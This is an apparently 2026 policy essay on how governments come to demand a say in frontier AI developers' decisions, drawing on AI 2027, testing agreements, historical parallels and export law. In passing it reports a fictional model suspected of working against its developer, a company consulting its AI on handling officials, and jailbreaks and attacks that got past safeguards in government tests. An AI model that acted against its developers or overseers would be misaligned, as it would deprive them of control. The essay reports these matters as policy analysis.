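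For demands to grow, scientists, executives and officials would have to agree that AGI was close. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to help persuade them, and thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories was fairly likely to be a major factor. He also expected the government to respond late and clumsily. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the full-scale American effort didn't begin until December 1941.

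So far, Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about what would prompt the government to act than about how it would act. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecast against events up to 21 May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. Since then, officials have seen alarming demonstrations of hacking and have suspected that China had access to Mythos. They responded by restricting who could use the models. The September accord was voluntary in roughly Aschenbrenner's sense, but it left the companies separate and answerable to their own boards. His deadline is still one to two years away, and the atomic precedent suggests that a slow start doesn't rule out a sudden change.

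*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for government involvement mainly because of spying. It says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and cites a recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A government that accepted this argument would start with guards, background checks and secure buildings. It could control all of these and still let the company decide what its AI worked on, although officials who control a building tend to learn what happens inside.

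*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a government project and proposes ways to run it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. For example, engineers would need the board's approval before letting the AI change the code that trains its successor without a person checking each change. Before each new stage, the project would need a positive argument that going ahead was safe, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

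This is the clearest description of how officials might take part in decisions about internal use. Under the September accord, by contrast, no official can refuse a training run.

A multilateral project, in which several democracies shared control, looks further away than a national one because the partners would all need access to the system. American officials spent much of 2026 restricting foreign access, even for British testers.

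### A committee after a leak

In *AI 2027*, officials see the technology early and repeatedly but take eight months to demand a share in running OpenBrain, the company developing it. OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the American testing institute in February 2027, partly because only the executive branch could still stop the company. The officials are most interested in cyberwarfare. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president's advisers say this would ruin a company that is producing valuable results, so the president adds security requirements to its defence contract instead.

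The government then makes further demands, nearly all about secrecy. After Chinese spies steal a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By August the government is wiretapping employees and drafting plans to seize weaker companies' data centres for OpenBrain, but it still leaves research decisions to the company.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a whistleblower gives the press a memo in October saying that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the already nervous White House expands the same contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The administration considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee soon has to consider whether to stop all internal use of the model, which gives officials a part in the most important decision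 about it.

The scenario is fiction, and its authors have since moved back their median forecast for AI that fully automates coding by about a year and a half. But it makes the plausible claim that private briefings lead officials to protect the system from foreigners, while only a public scandal makes them question the company's own use of it.

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 was a milder version of that leak. In response, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, a fellow Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The administration met the developers nine days later and set dates for carrying out the accord, but as far as the public record shows, it didn't ask for a place on any developer's committee.

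### Soft nationalization

Some forecasters expect officials to add controls one at a time, each in response to a new security worry, and stop when the worry goes away, rather than act through a merger or a single committee. Officials might begin with early access and incident reports, then station a government liaison in the company, as inspectors already work full-time at American nuclear plants. Later they could vet customers, require permission for large training runs and take seats on the board. Full ownership would be a last resort, because the companies are enormous, the legal fight would be long, and officials could probably get the security they wanted with less control.

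This forecast fits 2026 better than the others because officials gained several kinds of control over releases without owning anything. But it is also the easiest to satisfy, since almost anything a government does to a company will look like one of the steps. Its claim that control will grow over time is more testable, and in 2026 control both rose and fell. The government lifted the Fable controls within weeks, and officials asked for less in the September accord than they had taken in June.

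In 2026 officials mostly used controls that affect customers and military use, and left training runs and computing power alone. One explanation comes from forecasters of soft nationalization, who expect Washington to avoid anything that slows American development unless rivals such as China agree to slow down too. Restricting customers barely reduces the country's lead, whereas limiting the number of AI agents designing the next model would reduce it directly. If officials see AGI development as a race, a company's internal decisions could be the ones they least want to interfere with.

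### Public ownership

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited by Lichtenberg. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards.

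The pressure for both proposals came from voters worried about jobs and the power held by a few technologists, and had little to do with testing. It also came from a developer, since Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders's announcement. Although a company may offer a stake to prevent a demand from officials, the offer is not itself a demand.

Ownership also wouldn't necessarily give officials a role in decisions about AGI. The size of their stake would matter less than the right to ask about the company's plans and get an answer. A government with 10% of the shares and no board seat would collect dividends but might know no more about the company's internal models than any other investor. Under Sanders's bill, the public's directors could ask how much computing power was going to the next model and vote against the plan.

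David Sacks objected that nationalization would speed up a merging of companies and government that was already under way, and could leave America with a Chinese-style system of social control. Aschenbrenner also feared concentrated power, but he had favored government control. He thought a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and a military chain of command were the only proven checks on such power. They disagree about which concentration of power is easier to correct, and neither has an answer to the possibility that officials with exclusive access to AGI would use it to seize power.

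Another objection is that the public might be paying for losses. OpenAI's internal documents projected that it would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, which is why Lichtenberg called a purchased stake "a bailout in a blazer". A tax paid in shares would avoid the purchase price, but the public would still share in any later losses. Owning part of a developer would also give the government a financial reason to allow early releases, which would conflict with any responsibility it had to ask for delays.

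In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call for public ownership if the companies fail, which is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's reason. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

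They regard AGI as a fanciful goal and would have the laboratories work on making AI useful to the public. Readers of Schneier's blog replied that someone would buy the companies if they collapsed, and that the current administration would use public AI for authoritarian purposes. The second reply seems stronger, because the proposal depends on democratic oversight working well.

A developer with an AGI that did most intellectual work would be unlikely to go bankrupt, so bankruptcy probably stops being a route to government ownership as AGI approaches. Anthropic went public in the autumn, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day of the Axios report, but that is far from collapse.

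### Whether officials would act in time

AGI would strengthen every motive that officials had in 2026. They would have more to fear from an accident and more to gain from using the system, and a rival that got it first would be more dangerous. Officials would therefore probably make similar demands about the release and military use of an AGI. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, so it would be very unlikely to stay silent about releasing an AGI to everyone. The Pentagon wouldn't accept two restrictions on Claude, and it would be even less willing to accept them on a far more useful system.

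The record is a poor guide to how officials would respond to a company's internal use of AGI. Anthropic said publicly in August that it was using Model 2 heavily and keeping it in-house, and no government request about that use is publicly known. This is weak evidence that officials were indifferent, because Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump that had produced Mythos, and officials may have asked in private. But it suggests that knowing about a powerful internal model isn't enough to produce a visible demand.

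Faster AI research could make a late demand useless. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company would make two months of progress at the old pace during a 30-day review. By September 2027 in the scenario *AI 2027*, the company makes a year's progress in AI methods every week, so it would make more than four years' progress during the same review. Officials would finish testing a system that the company had already replaced several times. They would do better to ask for a say in the next training run before there is a system to test.

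The developers may slow down voluntarily. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Executives at both companies have publicly supported limits on the pace of development. A slowdown would give officials more time, provided no competitor kept going.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Stix and colleagues note that a company might restrict its best system to a few teams or even to its leaders, leaving few people able to warn anyone. The companies have been fairly open so far. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an independent review of Anthropic's August disclosures, Zvi (2026) thought the company had revealed a lot that it didn't have to. Yet Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer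 registered improvements, so even an honest developer may be unable to tell officials what they need to know.

A developer with AGI might also be harder to pressure. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a contract within hours. If one company had an AGI and the others were a year behind, the government would have no substitute, so threatening to buy elsewhere would achieve little. The company could also ask its AI how to handle the government, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

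A government that gets access late would still have police, courts and control over the electricity supply. Officials can cut the power to a data centre without understanding what runs inside it, but that doesn't let them move 40,000 AI workers from research to cyber defence or work out whether the next training run is safe. Late access might therefore not stop officials from demanding a role, but it would probably make their demands cruder, such as a shutdown or a takeover where a smaller change would have been enough.

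Stix and colleagues suggest giving selected government agencies a description of a system's abilities and safeguards before the company starts using it internally. In exchange, the government could help with energy and security, which developers need and struggle to provide alone. A draft bill in Congress would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies. Either arrangement would let officials object before the system began building its successor.

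## Whether access itself causes the demand: comparison cases

Evaluators stationed inside a developer would see far more than CAISI does now, but that wouldn't necessarily lead officials to demand more. Early access, alarming abilities and political attention all grew together in 2026, so events that year can't show which of them officials were responding to. Cases where only one was present are more useful, and there are a few from just before Mythos.

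### American testers before April 2026

American testers had held an early-access agreement with Anthropic for 20 months, under two presidents with opposite views on regulating AI, when officials objected to the company's plan for Mythos.

One of the first models the government testers evaluated was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The testers shared their findings with Anthropic, which released the model on 22 October. NIST mentioned no request to delay the release. By contrast, in June 2026 the government blocked two models about a day after hearing of a jailbreak.

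Sonnet had few dangerous abilities for a jailbreak to unlock. It was fairly poor at hacking, solving 13 of the American institute's 40 exercises, one fewer than the best comparison model. Its limited abilities are probably the main reason for the different reactions. But Anthropic's relations with the government had also broken down by 2026, and the news about Fable came from Amazon's chief executive rather than a laboratory.

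OpenAI's o1 is a useful case because security agencies helped test it. The same institutes evaluated the model before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the American hacking tests. The model solved 18 of the 40 exercises, compared with 14 for the best earlier model, but did worse than an earlier model on the main British hacking test. Again, NIST mentioned no request about the release. The first known request of that kind before a launch came 18 months later, over GPT-5.6.

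For more than a year before Mythos, officials had a way, at least on paper, to hear about these results if they wanted to. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), President Biden told the institute to share the risks it found, and suggested remedies, with the national security adviser as well as the developer. The president was to get a report at least once a year. Biden also gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

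The testers had some influence over safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an attack by CAISI on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI. OpenAI changed its products in response. Nothing in its account suggests that either government asked for a say in whether to release those products.

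American officials had earlier made one important demand for information. In October 2023, ten months before the first testing agreements, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Trump rescinded that order within days of taking office in January 2025, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The testers kept their access, so for more than a year officials saw new models while formally demanding less than before.

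This is fairly good evidence that access for testing isn't enough to make officials demand a role in release decisions, though they may have made private requests that left no record.

### What changed in spring 2026

Both the models and the officials in charge changed between the o1 test and the dispute over Mythos. In December 2024 the testers' most striking result was that o1 solved three cryptography exercises that no comparison model had. By April 2026 the vice president was warning chief executives about attacks on banks and water plants. A change of party can't explain the difference, because the president who had rescinded Biden's order also signed the June 2026 order.

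The security agencies gained more authority over testing they already knew about. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pushing to give security more weight in model evaluations, and the June order was a victory for them. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Gold reported that by late June companies could no longer tell which agency was directing policy.

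CAISI was the government's main tester of unreleased models, and it lost influence just as the demands began, which counts against the view that access drives demands. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing. If so, they already wanted control and were using it to get better access.

But the effect of access may depend on who has it. NSA staff had used Mythos themselves, and their agency has both a reason to worry about hacking and the standing to be heard at the White House. The o1 test is some evidence that Mythos's abilities mattered too, because NSA experts saw o1 early and no known demand followed. However, they had only a short time with o1 and were helping another agency's testers.

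Early access could also reduce demands if what officials see reassures them. Officials who saw one unremarkable model after another in 2024 and 2025 had some reason to leave the companies alone. The Cairo Review lists "loss of visibility" among the things that could push Washington towards harder control. The term refers to a big training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late or can't evaluate for themselves.

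### Britain: deep access and little leverage

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the US institute signed its agreements with the two companies. UK AISI has more money than any other government-backed AI testing body, and it has had deeper access from OpenAI than its American counterpart has. If access by itself led officials to demand a role in release decisions, Britain should have been the first country to ask for one.

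The AI Security Institute's known requests have been much more modest. Its stated aims, in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, are to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure, and neither aim requires a say over who gets a model.

Events in September 2026 showed that Britain had little influence over the companies. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to some American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said "Because they're American companies" in defence of the White House's request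 to hold back new models.

British officials played down the effect of the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations arguing for a single set of global principles on AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He told reporters that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

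So Britain had plenty of access and asked mainly to keep it. British officials might still accept a say over releases if they were offered one. But a government that can't enforce a demand, and might lose its access by making one, has good reason not to make one. Burnham's campaign for global principles may be how a country with weak leverage makes the demand, since common rules would give Britain influence over American companies that it can't get by itself.

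The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can require information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under the AI Act, but developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator, according to RUSI. Developers may therefore be most open with the governments least able to make demands. If so, a simple comparison of governments would understate how much access matters.

### China: control without a testing agreement

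Chinese officials can influence a developer without a voluntary agreement. The Cairo Review describes many tools they can use, including filing requirements for models, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. A company that ignored an official suggestion might find it harder to get chips or state customers.

In China, the state's power over companies came first and gave it access to their models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence opinion. China had no frontier model then, and the rules were largely about political content. Officials already wanted a say over chatbots that could barely write a working program, because even a weak model can give an embarrassing answer about the Party. American officials were worried about hacking, so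 they had no comparable reason to act until models became good at hacking.

The same officials have been careful about using their power to take over companies. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers guiding companies to owning them because its best developers depend on young engineers who can easily change jobs, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A laboratory that spent its time writing reports for ministries might lose its researchers and fall behind. The magazine thinks harder measures would become likely if, for example, a company became strategically indispensable and resisted guidance.

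Developers in China rarely have open disputes with the government, but officials may still ask for a lot, because a company that expects to lose a dispute will usually comply before one starts. The Chinese case shows fairly clearly that a government can have a large role in decisions about AI without first getting voluntary previews. It provides less evidence of how much Chinese officials know about the most advanced models, or what they would demand if one of those models were an AGI.

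### Nuclear fission: two years from warning to control

Physicists told the American government about nuclear fission within months of its discovery. In March 1939, Enrico Fermi explained to navy officers that uranium might make an immensely powerful explosive. The officers wanted to hear about further results but didn't try to direct his work. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt that October and led to a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000.

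Officials had been told what fission might do, but nobody could show them that a bomb was practical. In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that it was, estimating that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort and limited policy decisions to a few senior people. The army took over in 1942, after the United States had entered the war.

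The scientists who had alerted the government to fission soon had little say over its use. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender. Truman apparently never saw the petition. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of the material for bombs and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

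Access mattered, since Roosevelt couldn't have taken charge of a project he had never heard of. Yet for two years it led only to a committee and small grants. A credible estimate and the approach of war then quickly changed the government's attitude. This suggests that an AGI briefing that officials ignore may still prepare them to act later, once someone shows them the technology works.

The atomic bomb case is a poor guide to what would happen to an AGI developer, though. In 1941 there was no private bomb business for officials to take over, and Szilard and his colleagues wanted the government's money. An AGI developer could already have a working system and hundreds of millions of customers.

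### The Data Encryption Standard: a reviewer changes the product

The closest older parallel to testing an AI model before release is probably the American government's review of an IBM cipher in the 1970s. The National Bureau of Standards wanted a common method for banks and federal agencies to encrypt data. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau, which had few cryptographers of its own, asked the NSA to examine it.

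The NSA had a conflict of interest because it both protected American communications and broke foreign ones. A cipher too weak would expose American banks, but one too strong might one day protect the agency's targets. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

The key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Cutting eight bits therefore divides the search time by 256. If a machine needed 256 days to try every 64-bit key, it would need one day for 56 bits and less than six minutes for 48.

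NSA staff also helped keep the cipher strong by asking IBM to keep a powerful method of attack secret. IBM's designers had discovered the method and built the cipher to resist it, and they kept it secret as asked. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. Outside experts had complained from the beginning that the key was too short, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a key in under three days.

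This case best supports the idea that access leads to demands, because the agency saw a specific design and asked for a specific change. A reviewer who had only known that IBM was working on a cipher couldn't have asked for a key eight bits shorter. But the NSA had wanted to read other people's messages for decades before it saw IBM's design, so access shaped its request without creating its wish for influence. The agency also had leverage, since IBM stood to gain from a federal standard and needed the government's permission to sell encryption abroad.

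The agency's influence didn't last. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones to which the government would hold spare keys. Hardly anyone bought it. By then programmers could copy strong encryption software around the world in minutes, and officials could no longer control who used the technology, even though they understood it well.

### Imaging satellites: a power reserved before launch

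American intelligence agencies had been photographing other countries from orbit since 1960, so when Congress made it easier for companies to sell satellite images in 1992, officials didn't need early access to the companies' images to understand their uses. The government reserved the right to limit what companies photographed or sold when national security required it. This power, known as shutter control, was a condition of the licence for Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to pick out objects about a metre across, which went into orbit in 1999.

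Officials therefore made the demand years before the product existed. They knew from their own satellites that a sharp picture of an airfield could give away an attack, so they could write the condition without seeing any commercial images.

Officials also did not use shutter control when they had an obvious occasion. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and kept the rights for two. The purchase kept the images from everyone else, gave the military extra pictures and avoided a court case with news organisations, which had argued that shutter control was unconstitutional. The satellite was no more capable than it had been in September, but the United States was now at war.

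The satellite case suggests that access to an AI model should matter most when officials have no experience with anything similar. Officials didn't need to inspect Ikonos because they had 40 years of experience with similar machines. No government is known to have an AGI of its own, so officials would have to learn about one from a developer, from spies or from the news. Early access would therefore be more useful to them than it was for satellites. Even without it, they could still write a broad rule, such as requiring any company with an AGI to let the government restrict foreign users.

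### How often the government has been in control

Three historical cases are too few to show what usually happens. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a broader list of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious goals that scientists set out to reach, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. In an exploratory analysis of a slightly adjusted version of the list, the US government controlled the equivalent of 7.7 innovations, or 28%.

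"Control" here means that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. Joint projects with companies count if the government had at least half the power, but ordinary regulation does not count. Some cases count as fractions, such as the electronic computer, which counts as one third under government control.

The rate was higher in the world wars and the Cold War than at other times:

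| Group of innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.37 of 15.5 | 35% |
| Other years | 2.33 of 12 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

The analysis used the first two rates by period to make rough forecasts for AGI. Its cold-war scenario has ten years of rivalry with China, followed by a period in which 70% of years are peaceful. The rate for that later period is 0.7 × 19% plus 0.3 × 35%, or about 24%. A public forecast from 2024 gave a 56% chance of AGI within ten years, so the combined estimate is 0.56 × 35% plus 0.44 × 24%, or about 30%. The same method gives about 20% for a peaceful scenario. If AGI now seems much more likely to arrive within the first ten years, the cold-war estimate moves towards 35% and the peaceful estimate towards 19%.

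Costs are adjusted for the size of the economy, so a 1943 project can count as a billion-dollar one even if it cost less at the time. AGI would almost certainly belong in the expensive group. But that group has only eight members, and if one more of them had been a government project, the rate would rise from 38% to 50%. Cost and conflict are also hard to separate, because governments tend to pay for enormous research projects when they are afraid of another country.

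Readers of the analysis objected to some of the scoring. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers built it without the government, although the armed forces later became the industry's most important customer. By the same reasoning, AI might always count as private because academics invented neural networks. The analysis acknowledges this problem and the omission of cases such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. It seems reasonable to conclude from it that full control is fairly common but far from certain, without putting much weight on the difference between 24% and 38%.

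These figures also don't measure how often officials asked for any role, which matters most here. That share would surely be higher than 28%, since the NSA got a shorter key without controlling half the decisions about IBM's cipher, and the White House delayed GPT-5.6 without running OpenAI. The list also doesn't record who had early access, so it can't show whether access made control more likely.

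### Does every strategic technology come under state authority?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It argues that governments take authority over every dual-use technology that changes the balance of state power. Its examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. On this view, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon followed an old pattern, and AI companies were naive to expect an exception.

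Grogan's "every" and the 28% can both be right, because they refer to different things. Grogan is talking about authority over national security applications. A government can decide how its army uses lorries without controlling the lorry industry. The narrower claim, that states insist on deciding how their armed forces use a technology, is plausible and helps to explain the dispute over Claude. But it doesn't imply that officials will decide when a company releases its next model or how the company uses it internally.

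Cryptography is also too weak an example for Grogan's argument. Grogan concedes that the government lost its fight over encryption once the software had spread, but argues that the government first established the principle of sovereign access. That principle is of little use to officials because they can't enforce it on people who download free software. AI models that anyone can download might escape government control in the same way.

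The larger difficulty is selection bias, where the choice of cases affects the answer. People usually call a technology strategic after governments have fought over it, so a writer who checks whether governments took an interest in strategic technologies will nearly always find that they did.

The same mistake is easy to make about access. Suppose that officials get early looks at 100 technologies and ask for a role in ten of them. A historian who studies only those ten will find that access came first every time, but will miss the 90 cases in which officials saw the technology early and didn't ask for a role. Those 90 are hard to study because historians rarely write about briefings that led to nothing. People remember Fermi's visit to the navy, for example, only because the bomb worked.

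The tests of Sonnet and o1 are valuable because NIST published them at the time, before anyone knew whether a confrontation would follow. Britain's tests are useful for the same reason. The three historical cases are more suspect, since each is well known partly because the government ended up with a role.

Governments also don't get access at random. They look most closely at technologies that already worry them, which makes access seem to cause demands that the worry would have produced anyway. But developers may share the most with officials who have little ability to act on what they learn, which would make access seem to matter less than it does. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

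Even so, the cases rule out the simplest versions of the claim. Officials in China and in the satellite case secured a role without voluntary previews, so access isn't necessary. It also isn't sufficient, since American testers in 2024 and the navy in 1939 had early knowledge and demanded very little. Demands over releases and use became much more likely when officials believed a technology was powerful and they had some way to make a developer listen. Access most clearly affected the details, such as the length of IBM's key or the limits on GPT-5.6.

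| Case | Access | Capability | Leverage | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing of AI, August 2024 to March 2026 | Testing before release | Modest at hacking in the 2024 tests | Strong, but little used over releases | Mostly fixes to safeguards |
| US and new AI models, April to July 2026 | Testing, briefings and use by the NSA | Advanced hacking | Strong | Limits on customers, a delay and an 18-day block |
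| UK AISI | Deep testing access, partly interrupted in 2026 | Modest at first, later advanced hacking | Weak | Better safeguards and continued access |
| China | Assessments that the state requires | Below the frontier when the rules began | Very strong | Checks on public services and support for state plans |
| Fission, 1939 to summer 1941 | Scientists' warnings | Unproven | Strong, but little used | Very little |
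| Fission, October 1941 to 1946 | Complete, through a government project | A practical bomb, then a working one | Very strong | Direction, then ownership |
| Data Encryption Standard, 1970s | NSA review before adoption | Encryption that was hard to break | Strong, through the federal standard and export permits | A shorter key and secrecy about one attack |
| Imaging satellites, 1992 to 2001 | No preview needed | Well understood from spy satellites | Strong, through licences and money | A right to restrict images, then exclusive purchase |

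## The legal powers behind a government's request

No American statute lets officials license frontier models, and the June 2026 executive order couldn't create a licensing requirement on its own. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order invokes no statute, so courts would probably block any attempt to make its review compulsory. When officials ask a developer for something, their legal leverage comes from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign armies or getting steel to tank factories.

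| Power | Who can use it | What triggers it | Role it can secure | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A risk from foreign access to a technology | Blocking, or choosing who gets access | Use by Americans, if the company can tell them apart |
| Defense Production Act | The president | A national defence need | Being informed, and possibly directing use | Products the company doesn't supply, on a narrow reading |
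| Supply-chain designation | Defense Department, in the Claude dispute | A risk of sabotage or manipulation | None directly, but it punishes refusal | The department's own systems and its contractors' work for it |
| Procurement terms | Any agency that buys a model | A purchase | Setting terms for government use | A developer that won't sell |
| Secrecy orders | Agencies that can classify information | Harm to national security from disclosure | Blocking publication | Most private research |

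### The June letter as a legal instrument

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, usually through public lists of items and destinations. It can also write privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

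Lutnick's letter of 12 June used this tool much more broadly. It required a licence for transfers of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The first, section 4817 of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

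Neither fits the letter well. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary impose interim controls by informing a single company, but only for technologies that several agencies have identified together in a process that includes public comment. The secretary must also consider which countries and end users are involved, which is hard to reconcile with one rule for all foreigners. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process.

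Section 744.22 doesn't require that process, but it concerns foreign military intelligence, not ordinary uses such as a Canadian nurse asking Fable to summarise a medical article. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide rule unprecedented.

An official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That is a reason to delay release to anyone who might leak or misuse the model, including Americans. Officials seem to have wanted a general delay and used export law because it let them impose one in an afternoon.

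Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, a job he attributed to CAISI. If that is right, testing access contributed more to the order than the reports about Amazon suggest. But Kessler didn't describe any CAISI finding, and an official defending an order has good reason to cite a government evaluation rather than a company's tip as its basis.

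### Is using a model an export?

If an American engineer in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the "deemed export" rule treats it as an export to Canada. The rule covers foreign nationals inside the United States unless they are lawful permanent residents, but it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code.

Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends prompts and gets answers, but doesn't see the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website.

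Commerce's best reply is probably that enough access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. According to the Harvard essay, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

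The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, but thought whether it applied depended on what Commerce was controlling. Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A model's dangerous answers might also qualify, since instructions for building a cyberattack tool could be information "necessary" to develop a controlled item. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. Controlling all remote access is the hardest case. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

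For an AGI, a control on the weights might matter more than a control on customers. A company that kept the system to itself would have no foreign customers, but it would probably have foreign researchers. Commerce could require a licence before any of them worked with the weights. That would give officials some influence over internal use, but only over who worked on the system. The rule might also exclude the people best able to fix a dangerous fault, as Rozenshtein warned about Anthropic's staff.

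Export controls are much weaker once a developer has published a model. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and officials could not retrieve the copies by sending a letter.

### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown

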